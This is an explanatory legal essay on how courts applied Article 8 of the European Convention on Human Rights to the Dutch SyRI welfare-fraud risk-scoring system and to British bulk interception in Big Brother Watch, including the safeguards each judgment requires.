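# Article 8 review of welfare fraud algorithms and bulk surveillance: the SyRI and Big Brother Watch judgments

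## What Article 8 protects and how courts apply its proportionality test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with them only if it has a basis in law, pursues one of a short list of aims and goes no further than is necessary in a democratic society. Courts developed this test in cases about phone taps, police files and house searches, and have since applied it to government systems that process data on very large numbers of people. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court refused to apply the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government files to detect welfare and tax fraud. Fifteen months later, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021)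 set conditions for bulk interception, in which intelligence services capture large volumes of communications from many people, most of whom are of no interest to them.

### The Convention and the courts that apply it

The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Anyone who thinks a member state has violated it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts. A case that raises a new question normally goes to a Chamber of seven judges. Either side can then ask for a referral to the Grand Chamber, whose seventeen judges give a final judgment. In *Big Brother Watch*, a Chamber found violations in September 2018, some of the applicants asked for a referral that December, and the Grand Chamber ruled in May 2021.

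National courts also apply the Convention, and Dutch courts have an unusual reason to do so. The Dutch Constitution forbids judges to test Acts of Parliament against the Constitution itself. Under Articles 93 and 94, however, treaty provisions that bind all persons have force in the Netherlands, and courts must not apply a statute that conflicts with them. Article 8 is such a provision, so a civil court hearing a claim that the state acted unlawfully can hold that part of an Act has no binding effect. The Act stays on the statute book, and Parliament can amend it. Dutch judges start from the Strasbourg Court's reading of Article 8 because the Netherlands has accepted that Court's jurisdiction.

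### The test, step by step

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), a digest of case law that the Court's registry prepares and that does not bind the judges, sets out the order of the test. This section applies the test to a small Dutch project, Waterproof, as an illustration and not as an account of a court's ruling. From 2005 the project checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Officials linked water companies' consumption figures to the records of the regional water boards, which hold details of households and charge them for waste water. Somebody who uses almost no water at the registered address may be living elsewhere, perhaps with a partner whose income would reduce the benefit. The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost* reports that the state's lawyer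 in the SyRI dispute also gave low water consumption as an example.

Courts first consider whether there has been an interference. The complainant must show that the matter falls within one of the four protected interests, and the court then decides whether the state has intruded on it. For personal data the threshold is low. In *Case of S and Marper v the United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment on police DNA records, the European Court of Human Rights held that storing personal data directly affects private life, whether or not anybody later uses them. On that reasoning, Waterproof interfered with the private life of every claimant whose figures officials linked, including those whose water use looked normal.

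The state must then show that the interference was in accordance with the law. It needs a basis in domestic law, though not necessarily an Act of Parliament. People must be able to find the rule and foresee, with a lawyer's help if necessary, when the authorities may use it, and the rule must limit officials' discretion. How precise it must be depends on the field and on whom it addresses. In *Vukota-Bojić v. Switzerland* (2016), the state lost because the provisions under which an insurer had watched a woman after an accident were not clear enough. If the state fails this test, it loses without the court having to ask whether the measure was worthwhile. For Waterproof, a statute that named water companies among the suppliers of data, and fraud checks as the purpose, would meet this test much better than a general duty to pass on "necessary information".

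Next, the state must name a legitimate aim from the list in Article 8(2), which includes national security, the prevention of crime and the economic wellbeing of the country. Governments seldom fail this step, and the Court usually deals with it briefly. Protecting public money from benefit fraud fits easily under economic wellbeing.

The state must also show that the interference is necessary in a democratic society, which is harder. It must demonstrate a pressing social need, so it is not enough for the interference to be useful, reasonable or desirable. The government behind Waterproof would have to show that claimants' false statements about where or with whom they live cost enough to justify searching water records.

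National authorities first assess whether an interference is necessary, and the European Court leaves them some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation. The margin is narrower, and the Court's review stricter, where the measure touches something intimate or central to a person's identity, or where most European states agree on how to protect the interest at stake. It is wider where no such agreement exists. For a benefit check, the Court would probably allow a fairly wide margin on whether fraud needs fighting at all, and a narrower one on how much personal data officials may take to fight it.

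A national judge is in a different position, because an international court grants the margin of appreciation to a state, and the judge is part of that state. The Hague District Court still treated the margin as a reason for restraint towards the legislature, but it did not limit itself to a marginal review and tested the SyRI legislation fully against Article 8(2).

Proportionality requires the state to give relevant and sufficient reasons for a measure, and the measure must interfere with private life no more than its aim can justify. Dutch courts also require subsidiarity, meaning that no less intrusive means could reasonably serve the same aim. (In Strasbourg, the word also refers to the principle that national authorities have primary responsibility for protecting rights, which Protocol No. 15 added to the Convention's preamble when it took effect in August 2021.) The Strasbourg Court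 is less strict about requiring the least intrusive means. It accepts that a legislature may choose a general rule over case-by-case decisions, even if the rule is hard on some individuals, but not where a person stands to lose their only home.

Applying the subsidiarity test takes judgement, because alternatives can intrude in different ways. Home visits would spare most claimants any check, but they bring an official into the homes of the rest. Linking water data intrudes less on each person but affects far more people. Water companies could instead report only the addresses with almost no consumption. That would be less intrusive than handing over every figure, and the state would need a good reason for not doing it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the way Waterproof linked records. At a hearing of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a witness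 recalled that in 2006 the authority could in principle accept automated linking, provided that risk indicators guided it.

The last step is the fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion, and in practice it overlaps with proportionality. A state can pass every earlier step and still fail this one. *Case of L.B. v. Hungary*, a 2023 Grand Chamber judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a man whose name and home address the tax authority had published online because he had not met his tax obligations. The Court accepted the scheme's aims and allowed Hungary a wide margin. But it treated the quality of parliamentary debate as part of the evidence, and found a violation because the legislature had not struck a fair balance between the public and private interests.

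In the water case, a court would weigh the money saved and public trust in the benefit system against the number of people checked, what a meter reveals about daily life, and the position of a claimant who used little water because of a long hospital stay. It would matter a great deal whether officials heard that claimant before they stopped the benefit. Dutch courts had already accepted some file linkage for selecting cases to inspect. The Hague District Court read those rulings as concerning exchanges of a limited set of data, with risk profiles based on objective criteria.

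### S. and Marper and the storage of personal data

The 2008 judgment on DNA records applies the whole test to a database. English police had taken fingerprints and cell samples from two people and made DNA profiles from the samples. One, a minor suspected of attempted robbery, was acquitted. The other was charged with harassing his partner, but the charge was dropped. The police kept the fingerprints, samples and profiles under legislation that allowed them to do so indefinitely.

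The British government defended this with figures. By September 2005 the national database held 181,000 profiles that would have been eligible for destruction at their owners' request under the rules before 2001. Of these, 8,251 had since matched crime-scene traces linked to 13,079 offences, including 109 murders. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime. But the figures did not show how many matches had led to convictions, or how many convictions had depended on keeping the samples of unconvicted people. In most of the cases the government cited, a suspect's profile had matched an older trace, and the police could have made that match without keeping profiles indefinitely.

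The "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power decided the case. Police could keep the material indefinitely, however minor the suspected offence or young the suspect, and no independent body reviewed whether keeping it was justified. The judges also saw a risk of stigma in treating people entitled to the presumption of innocence like convicts. They unanimously found that the United Kingdom had failed to strike a fair balance and had overstepped any acceptable margin of appreciation.

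Two passages have had the most influence. The first lists what the law on stored data must cover at a minimum: how long the authorities keep the data, how they store and use them, which third parties get access, how officials preserve integrity and confidentiality, and how they destroy the data. In the second, the judges rejected the government's argument that comparisons with other countries mattered less because Britain was ahead of them in using DNA. England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be the only jurisdictions in the Council of Europe that allowed indefinite retention for anyone suspected of any recordable offence. Among unconvicted people, Scotland kept the DNA only of adults charged with violent or sexual offences, for three years with a possible two-year extension. The judges held that this strong consensus narrowed Britain's margin of appreciation, and that a state claiming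 a pioneer role in new technology bears "special responsibility for striking the right balance". The Hague District Court later applied this responsibility to SyRI, although the Dutch legislature had claimed no such role.

### Why safeguards decide legality and necessity together

In *S. and Marper*, the Grand Chamber did not decide whether the British statute was precise enough to meet the quality-of-law requirement. It found that question too closely related to whether the interference was necessary, so it moved directly to necessity. The Hague District Court did the same with the SyRI legislation. The European Court of Human Rights' guide lists further examples, including *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), on interception, and *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), on facial recognition.

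Legality and necessity are distinct requirements in principle, but they overlap when the state processes data secretly or on a large scale. Legality concerns whether people can know the rule and whether it restrains officials, while necessity concerns whether the benefit of the intrusion justifies the harm. People who do not know that the state has used their data cannot contest the use, and a court reviewing the legislation itself may have no individual decision to examine. The court can still check who may order the processing under the statute, which data it covers, when officials must delete the data and who supervises them. Those limits make the power foreseeable and keep it from reaching further than its aim requires, so a gap in them counts against the state under both requirements.

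A recent Bulgarian case followed this pattern. According to Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog on the Court's case law, the judges held that Bulgaria's rules on covert agents lacked the minimum safeguards against arbitrariness and abuse. They treated review and supervision as the main way to limit the interference to what is necessary.

Some scholars think the method is too lenient on states. Duroy and Scheinin (2026) argue in *National Security as Exception* that in mass surveillance cases the Court has effectively replaced structured proportionality review with a review of procedure, so a government that sets up the right approvals and inspections can pass without showing that the surveillance is worth the intrusion. The objection is serious, but it does not apply to every case that merges the two steps. In *S. and Marper*, the judges merged them and still examined what the government's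 crime figures proved.

### Three principles from EU data protection law

Courts that review data systems also draw on European Union law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a distinct right to data protection, whereas the European Court of Human Rights derives one from the Convention's right to respect for private life. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, turns the Charter right into detailed duties for companies as well as public bodies. EU law may go further than the Convention, which sets a minimum.

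Three of the GDPR's principles matter most for systems like SyRI. Transparency requires organisations that process personal data to tell people, in plain and accessible language, who is processing their data, why, and how they can exercise their rights. Purpose limitation prohibits using data in ways incompatible with the specified purpose for which they were collected. Data minimisation restricts processing to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. In the Waterproof example, officials would have to tell claimants about the check. Water companies record consumption in order to send bills, so fraud detection is a new purpose that needs its own justification. And if the postal address and yearly total are enough to spot an empty home, officials should not ask for daily readings.

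The Hague District Court used these principles to interpret Article 8(2) because it considered the Convention's minimum protection no less extensive than the general principles of the Charter and the GDPR. The Strasbourg court has since moved in a similar direction. According to Lexploria's summary of *L.B. v. Hungary*, it considers purpose limitation and data minimisation when it reviews the publication of personal data. However, it takes these principles from the Council of Europe's own data protection convention and weighs them alongside other factors, such as the nature of the data and the risk of harm. Failure to meet one principle therefore counts against the state but does not by itself decide the case.

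## How SyRI worked and why its legal basis failed Article 8

Dutch officials linked files to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud for years before a statute regulated SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*). In 2003 the bodies that fought such fraud signed an agreement on joint intervention teams, under a national steering group. When the data protection authority criticised the Waterproof project, the social security investigation service moved the linking into a closed environment called the "black box", where it developed risk profiles for the teams until 2010.

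Between 2008 and 2014 the teams ran 160 projects and used SyRI or a precursor in 22 of them. They completed 21 of those 22, and 19 of the completed projects focused on addresses in a particular neighbourhood. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from January 2014 in the SUWI Act, which organises the Dutch work and benefit agencies. The government added detailed rules in a decree. The Hague District Court knew of five projects under the new rules, including ones in Rotterdam, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel.

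### From a request to a risk report

Only an alliance of at least two designated bodies could request the use of SyRI. These bodies included municipalities, the employee insurance agency, the social insurance bank, the tax and immigration services and the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate. Their request to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment had to state the project's objective and duration, the data each body would supply, and the proposed indicators and risk model. Each body itself checked that its data were necessary and that the harm to the people concerned was proportionate. The steering group then advised the minister, who announced the start of an approved project in the Government Gazette.

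The decree allowed 17 categories of data. They covered work, fines and other sanctions, taxes, property, grounds for refusing benefits, business activities, housing, identity, civic integration duties, compliance history, student finance, pensions, reintegration duties, debts, benefits and allowances, permits, and whether a person had health insurance. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, found it difficult to think of personal data that the list would leave out.

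The participants sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The bureau merged the files and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes. A separate key file recorded which code belonged to whom, so the coding was reversible, although the legislator had described the analysis as anonymous. Software compared the coded records with the risk model and marked potential hits. The bureau then used the key to decode the hits, sent them to the minister and destroyed its remaining files within four weeks.

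An analysis unit of the inspectorate examined the decrypted hits, removed false positives and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister sent a risk report on each of these cases to the bodies that needed it. The police and prosecutors could not request a SyRI project, but they could ask for risk reports. The authorities could not base a sanction on a risk report alone.

The minister kept each report in a register for up to two years, and recipients had to give feedback on the outcome within 20 months so that the inspectorate could adjust the model. Nobody had to tell the person concerned about the report. People could ask to see what the register held on them, but they had little reason to ask unless they already suspected they were in it.

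### An invented score

The State told the court that a risk model consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off point. Each indicator carried points, with more points for less probable circumstances, and a case that scored below the cut-off did not become a potential hit. Because the actual indicators, points and cut-off stayed secret, the model below is invented, although some of its indicators resemble examples the government gave in Parliament. Its links are the connections between files. For example, the first indicator needs both tax and social assistance records.

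| Invented indicator | Points | Ms A | Mr B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank account known to the tax service but not to the municipality | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Several vehicles registered in a short period | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Single person's benefit at an address shared with another claimant | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Earlier administrative fine | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total (cut-off: 8)** | | **8** | **6** |

Ms A reaches the cut-off, so the bureau decrypts her data. In fact she manages the account for her father and rents a room from the other claimant. Mr B trades in cars without declaring the income, but the model does not flag him. If the shared address were worth two points, the model would not flag Ms A either. With a cut-off of six, it would flag both.

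Awarding points for rarity creates another problem, because rare circumstances are not necessarily suspicious. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 claimants (3%) commit fraud, and that 200 claimants have an account unknown to the municipality. If six of those 200 commit fraud, their rate is also 3% and the indicator does not help identify fraud. If 100 of them do, their rate is 50% and the indicator is very useful. Such accounts are equally rare in both cases, so only the results of past investigations can show how many points to award for them.

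The State said that the inspectorate had validated its models and that the indicators had worked in practice, but The Hague District Court had no means of checking either claim. Someone in Ms A's position would have had even less information. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, or how people who were not the subject of a report could know that officials had processed their data on correct grounds.

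### What the court accepted

Several civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM) and the foundation Privacy First, sued the State in March 2018. The trade union federation FNV joined them. The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning and data mining. The State replied that it compared existing data using a simple decision tree. The court could not determine which description was correct because the State refused to disclose the model, in case people adapted their behaviour to it. The court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

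The Hague District Court reviewed the legislation fully but sided with the State on much of the case. It accepted that fighting fraud served the country's economic wellbeing and met a pressing social need. The State had put social security fraud at €153 million, with a further €135 million in resulting social damage, and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion. The claimants did not contest these figures. The court also held that risk profiling does not in itself violate Article 8 and that the purposes for which the agencies could share data were specific enough.

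The fraud figures show the size of the problem, which would have supported almost any measure against it, but not how much fraud SyRI found. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing, but the court held that a state need not prove beforehand that an instrument is effective to show a pressing social need. On this point the court required less of the State than the Strasbourg judges had of the British government in *S. and Marper*, where they examined what the DNA database had contributed to solving crimes.

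### Why the safeguards fell short

The Hague District Court ruled against the State on proportionality. It held that several defects, taken together, made the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

The legislation did not specify which facts could justify a suspicion of fraud or what kind of algorithm the model used. The human check did not make up for this, because the inspectorate's method of choosing the final cases was also secret. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards that could compensate for it, but it did not demand full publication. A law that kept the indicators secret but had independent experts test them might therefore have had a better chance of satisfying Article 8.

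Secrecy also determined how the court dealt with discrimination. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that officials who search a poor neighbourhood will find more irregularities there than in places they do not search, and that the results then confirm the neighbourhood's reputation. The court did not consider the choice of districts unlawful in every case, but it saw a risk that SyRI could make links based on bias, for instance against people with a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background. In the invented model, the three points for a shared address would go most often to people who cannot afford a home of their own. The judges had no figures on whom SyRI had flagged and did not find that it had discriminated, but they concluded that nobody could tell from the legislation whether the safeguards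 did enough to neutralise the risk of bias.

The remaining defect was that nobody independent reviewed a project before it began. Each agency assessed only its own files, although the intrusion came from combining them. A tax record and a housing record may each seem harmless alone but together reveal a good deal about how somebody lives. Given the amount of data, the court did not accept the separate checks as a substitute for weighing the whole combination against the project's purpose.

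The steering group could not fill this gap. Its advice was not binding and had no explicit basis in law, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat on the group, could take part in a project and made the final selection of cases. The State also had not assessed the effects of each project on data protection. It relied on a general assessment made before the GDPR applied, and could not explain why it would be unreasonable to require one for each project when there had been only five.

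### What the ruling decided and left open

The court declared that section 65 of the SUWI Act and chapter 5a of the decree, which together regulated SyRI, had no binding effect. It left in place section 64, which gives agencies a general power to exchange data to combat fraud. Formally, the declaration applies only to the successful claimants and those whose interests they represent, but Privacy First represents all Dutch citizens.

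Accounts of the case often describe a broader ruling than the court gave. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported that the court had ordered an end to the use of SyRI, and Privacy First wrote that the government had to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis. The operative part of the judgment contains neither order. The State could hardly continue with SyRI without a binding legal basis, but the ruling does not prohibit profiling in general.

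The judges did not test SyRI's algorithm or examine its code, error rates or individual risk reports. Two authors had joined the case as private individuals, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they could not show a concrete connection between their lives and SyRI's data processing. Few people could have shown one, because the system did not notify them.

The Hague District Court left several legal questions undecided, including whether the law was accessible and foreseeable enough. The claimants had invoked the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with significant effects, arguing that the inspectorate's check was not meaningful human intervention. The judges agreed that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned, even if no investigation followed, but did not decide whether the ban applied. They also did not rule on the Convention rights to a fair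 trial (Article 6) and an effective remedy (Article 13).

The court refused to order the State to give the claimants the risk models used in two projects. It held that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the State to disclose them, and it pointed the claimants to administrative proceedings. It also refused to order the destruction of all data collected through SyRI, because the request was too general and depended too much on individual circumstances.

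The State did not appeal. State Secretary Van Ark informed the lower house of this on 23 April 2020, according to Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), a letter to the cabinet on behalf of the claimants. The judgment is therefore final, but no higher Dutch court has reviewed its reasoning.

### Criticism of the reasoning

The court can be criticised for using EU data protection principles to interpret Article 8, because it gave little reason for reading them into the Convention's minimum protection and applied them without working through the GDPR's detailed rules and exceptions. But the State had implied in its own arguments that the legislation had to satisfy these principles. The main defects would also have counted against the State under *S. and Marper*, which requires clear rules and safeguards against arbitrary use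 of stored data. The main drawback of the court's approach is that it gave other agencies little guidance on when a risk score amounts to a prohibited automated decision.

Another objection is that the judgment focused on privacy. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had warned the court about the threat to the poorest in society. The court ruled against SyRI because the system was opaque, and did not decide whether the State may reserve such checks for poor districts. It discussed social security mainly as a system that fraud endangers, and hardly as a right of the people under scrutiny. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* nevertheless called the outcome a clear victory for residents of the targeted neighbourhoods.

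There are good reasons for this, since the claimants had based their case on Article 8 and the evidence would not have supported a finding of discrimination. The court also recognised that respect for private life includes protection against discrimination and stigmatisation when the state processes data. Even so, a government could publish its indicators, arrange an independent review and continue to search only poor neighbourhoods, and this judgment would give residents there limited help.

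The judges left the legislature room to try again with better drafting because their task was to decide whether this legislation satisfied Article 8, and they owed the legislature some restraint. The ruling can also look too modest for that reason, but whether this did any harm depends on what Parliament did next.

### The Data Processing by Partnerships Act

By May 2020 the SyRI claimants had written to the cabinet about another data-sharing bill. It became the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS, after its Dutch name), which Parliament passed in June 2024 and which took effect on 1 March 2025. 1848.nl's *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)* (2026) contains the government's letter of 20 November 2026 sending Parliament the first review of the Act's implementation.

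The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes the four kinds of existing partnership that the Act covers. The Financial Expertise Centre protects the integrity of the financial sector, iCOV traces hidden and possibly criminal assets, regional centres fight organised crime, and Care and Safety Houses deal with complex cases such as domestic violence. A separate amending act ensures that Parliament is involved when the government wants to add others.

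Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition* reports that the groups behind the SyRI case call the Act "Super SyRI". SyRI coalitie's *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) objects that public and private parties would pool suspicions, signals and blacklists as well as facts. The FNV and a benefit claimants' council feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. According to Computable, a Dutch trade publication, the data protection authority also opposed several drafts, and the government changed the bill before it passed.

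The label is partly fair. Routine benefit checks are not the Act's main purpose, and iCOV can only receive data about certain groups, such as people with a possible link to unexplained assets or fraud schemes, their relevant contacts, and people whose debts to the state may become uncollectable. This is narrower than screening a neighbourhood. But one iCOV product resembles SyRI. The *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) allows iCOV to apply predetermined indicators to pseudonymised data about people to describe a trend in a region, and then use the result to draw up reports on the assets or business relations of particular people.

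Of the court's objections, the Act addresses the lack of transparency most directly. A partnership that analyses data automatically must explain its patterns and indicators, or other underlying logic, to the public in an accessible way. It may not use algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check, and a human must assess how each result came about before it goes to anyone. How much the explanations help depends on their detail. Ms A could not have learned why the model flagged her from a published list of indicators without points or a cut-off. Computable reports that people receive a notification when the organisations exchange their data, which SyRI never required. The Act itself leaves it to a decree to divide information duties among the participants.

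The Act is less reassuring about the amount of data. Participants, which can include private parties, must supply the listed data that are necessary for the partnership's purpose unless they see weighty reasons not to. The partnerships may generally keep personal data for up to five years, compared with two under SyRI. The regional centres may also process data about sexual behaviour or orientation where necessary.

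The Act only partly meets the demand for independent review beforehand. Each partnership must have a committee that assesses whether new and changed processing is lawful. Unlike SyRI's steering group, the committee has a statutory basis, and it must check whether results can lawfully be passed to outsiders. But the participants set it up themselves, and within the partnership it can only propose solutions to the problems it finds. Periodic privacy audits, with copies sent to the data protection authority, add outside scrutiny once processing has begun.

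## The safeguards Big Brother Watch requires at each stage of bulk interception

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how American and British intelligence services monitored the internet. His documents indicated that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was storing huge volumes of traffic under the codename TEMPORA. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including Big Brother Watch, Amnesty International and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights. They thought GCHQ had probably intercepted their communications, but the government would neither confirm nor deny it.

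Most internet traffic between countries runs through undersea cables. Each cable may carry several bearers, which are separate links that an agency can tap. About 100,000 bearers connect the global internet. A message travels in small packets along whatever route is quickest and cheapest, so an email between two Londoners may pass through another country. GCHQ tapped a very small percentage of the bearers and searched the traffic with selectors, or search terms. One system kept only communications that matched a specific identifier of a known target, such as an email address. Another covered fewer bearers and used complex queries to pick out the communications most likely to have intelligence value.

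### Four stages of increasing intrusion

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages. Suppose a charity worker in Leeds emails a colleague in Amman. The agency first captures the email along with everything else on the same communications channel and retains it for a while. Software then applies the selectors, and the email matches because the colleague's address is one of them. Next, an analyst reads the email. Finally, the agency stores it, uses it in a report or passes it to another service, perhaps abroad.

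The judges held that Article 8 applies from the start of bulk interception, because storing data is itself an interference, as in *S. and Marper*, even if the data are in a code that only a computer can read. The British government had argued that the only meaningful interference came when the agency selected a communication for examination. The judges considered the intrusion fairly slight while the agency collects traffic and immediately discards parts of it. The intrusion grows as the agency singles out a person and learns more about them, so the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines the material.

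Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, who agreed that the UK had violated Article 8, thought the majority had underrated the interference with privacy at the first stage. At that stage the state already holds the communications of perhaps millions of people, and nobody outside the state knows how it decides what to discard. People who suspect their communications are being collected may also change what they write.

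The Grand Chamber applied the same safeguards to communications data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where. Even when encryption hides the content of an email, a few months of such data can reveal a person's friends, movements and habits.

### Adapting the Weber safeguards

The Court had developed its older list of safeguards in cases about phone taps in criminal investigations. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) it applied the list to a German system of strategic monitoring, and rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. Under these six "Weber safeguards", national law must set out:

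1. the offences that may lead to interception;
2. the categories of people whose communications the state may intercept;
3. a limit on the duration of interception;
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data;
5. the precautions for passing the data to others;
6. the circumstances in which officials may or must erase the data.

The last four safeguards also apply to bulk interception. The first two are hard to apply because an agency looking for unknown threats cannot name an offence in advance and captures the traffic of everyone who uses the bearer. The Grand Chamber replaced them with a looser requirement that the law state the grounds for bulk interception and the circumstances in which it may affect an individual's communications.

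For similar reasons, the Court called the requirement of reasonable suspicion "less germane" to bulk interception. Police who tap a suspect's phone are investigating a particular person or crime and can be asked what facts support their suspicion, whereas bulk interception is in principle preventive. To make up for the lost precision, the Court gave more weight to authorisation, supervision and later review, which it had previously considered alongside the six safeguards.

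This reasoning is weaker once an agency uses a strong selector, which points to an identifiable person. The agency should then be able to explain its interest in that person. The three concurring judges would have required it to show an objective observer that the person may be involved in activities that harm a specific national security interest, or may be in contact with someone who is. The majority did not explain why a preventive purpose should rule out such a test at that stage.

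In a separate opinion, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque also doubted that bulk interception was mainly aimed at people abroad. The government had told the Court that analysts might run many thousands of queries a week on the communications data of people known or believed to be in the UK.

### What end-to-end safeguards require

The Grand Chamber gave states a wide margin of appreciation in deciding whether they need bulk interception to protect national security, but a narrower one in how they run it. A government therefore has little to prove about why it needs such a system, but must show that it controls how the system is used.

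Big Brother Watch requires end-to-end safeguards for bulk interception. The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, a body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, and the operation must be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards. The authorising body need not be a court, but it must know the purpose of the interception and which bearers or routes the agency is likely to use.

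The British and Dutch governments argued that having to justify selectors in the authorisation would seriously limit the usefulness of bulk interception. The judges accepted that an agency could not list all its selectors, because it uses many and must be able to change them quickly. But the application must at least identify their types or categories. For each strong selector linked to an identifiable person, the agency must also record why its use is necessary and proportionate, and someone else within the agency must check that justification before the search.

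In the example of the email to Amman, the independent body might approve a category such as email addresses linked to a particular armed group, but it would not have to see the colleague's address. A second official at the agency would check the reasons for adding that address, and an outside supervisor could inspect the record later.

An independent authority must be able to supervise every stage, from the choice of bearers to the deletion of material. Anyone who suspects that their communications were intercepted must also have an effective remedy. The state need not notify people if they can complain without proving that it intercepted anything. The Grand Chamber thought such a complaints system could even work better than notification, since the agency may not know where a foreign target is, and national security exceptions could leave a duty to notify with little effect. The body that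 hears complaints must be independent of the executive and able to order the state, with binding force, to stop unlawful interception and destroy the material.

Big Brother Watch sets further conditions for sending material abroad. The law must specify when an agency may send it, the recipient must be able to store it securely and restrict its onward disclosure, and the transfers must be subject to independent control.

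The Court then makes a global assessment of the regime, including its operation in practice and any evidence of abuse. It asks whether national law clearly defines eight matters, listed below with the Grand Chamber's findings on the British system.

| What the law must define | Finding on the UK regime |
|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for authorising bulk interception | Broad, but other safeguards could compensate |
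| 2. Circumstances in which the state may intercept an individual's communications | Sufficiently foreseeable |
| 3. Procedure for authorisation | Inadequate |
| 4. Procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Adequate, apart from the controls on selectors and a vague ministerial certificate |
| 5. Precautions for passing material to others | Adequate |
| 6. Limits on duration and storage, and rules on deletion | Adequate, but the actual retention periods belonged in published rules |
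| 7. Supervision by an independent authority, and its powers over breaches | Independent and effective |
| 8. Independent review afterwards, and the reviewing body's powers over breaches | Robust |

### Why the British regime failed

The Grand Chamber found three fundamental deficiencies in the bulk interception system governed by section 8(4) of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. The Secretary of State, a government minister, issued the warrants, so nobody independent of the executive authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not mention categories of selectors, so the minister could not judge whether those categories were necessary and proportionate. Analysts could also use a strong selector without prior approval from anyone else in the agency.

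Under GCHQ's procedure for selectors, the analyst chose a reason from a drop-down menu and added an explanation. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, an independent supervisor who had to have held high judicial office, could audit the record, and in 2016 praised the quality of these explanations. An audit may improve later searches, but it comes too late to protect the person whose messages an analyst has already read.

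The minister's certificate described the material analysts could examine only in general terms, such as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". The judges held that this placed no meaningful restriction on access, which made the weak control of selectors worse.

Supervision was much stronger. In 2016 the Commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year. Agencies had two months to report on how they had acted on the office's recommendations. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal could hear complaints from anyone who suspected they were under surveillance, demand secret documents, cancel warrants and order the destruction of records.

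Pinto de Albuquerque thought the majority too generous here. The Prime Minister appointed the Commissioner, who worked part-time and had failed to discover that the agencies had unlawfully spied on two of the applicants. He considered the tribunal useless to people who had no idea anyone was watching them.

Even on the majority's more favourable view, good supervision and a robust remedy could not make up for the deficiencies in authorisation. All seventeen judges found a violation of Article 8.

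According to *UK surveillance regime* (2021), a press release from the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the judges also unanimously found that the rules for obtaining communications data from service providers violated Article 8 and Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. They were also unanimous that the bulk regime violated Article 10 because it did not sufficiently protect confidential journalistic material. By twelve votes to five, they found that the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign governments and intelligence agencies violated neither article.

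### Does procedure replace proportionality?

Many critics share Duroy and Scheinin's objection that the Court now reviews procedure instead of proportionality. They point out that in *Big Brother Watch* the Court called bulk interception vitally important without testing whether it works. The Grand Chamber relied in part on the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had seen much secret material and concluded that no alternative could replace the power. Duroy and Scheinin looked at six short case descriptions in the reviewer's 2015 report. None showed that an investigation had begun with bulk interception, and in at least four the authorities had used it to follow up an existing suspicion.

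They also argue that, because terrorists are so rare, a search through everyone's communications will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 plotters are hidden among 50 million people, and that a query finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. The query would flag 900 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be plotters.

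That is a serious problem for a query meant to discover unknown suspects, but it matters much less when the agency searches for a known suspect's email address. Even a poor query might help analysts who can compare its results with other leads, but only figures from the agencies could show how often this happens. Pinto de Albuquerque complained that the Court had not insisted on knowing how many selectors or bearers GCHQ used, and had in effect accepted the government's plea to be trusted.

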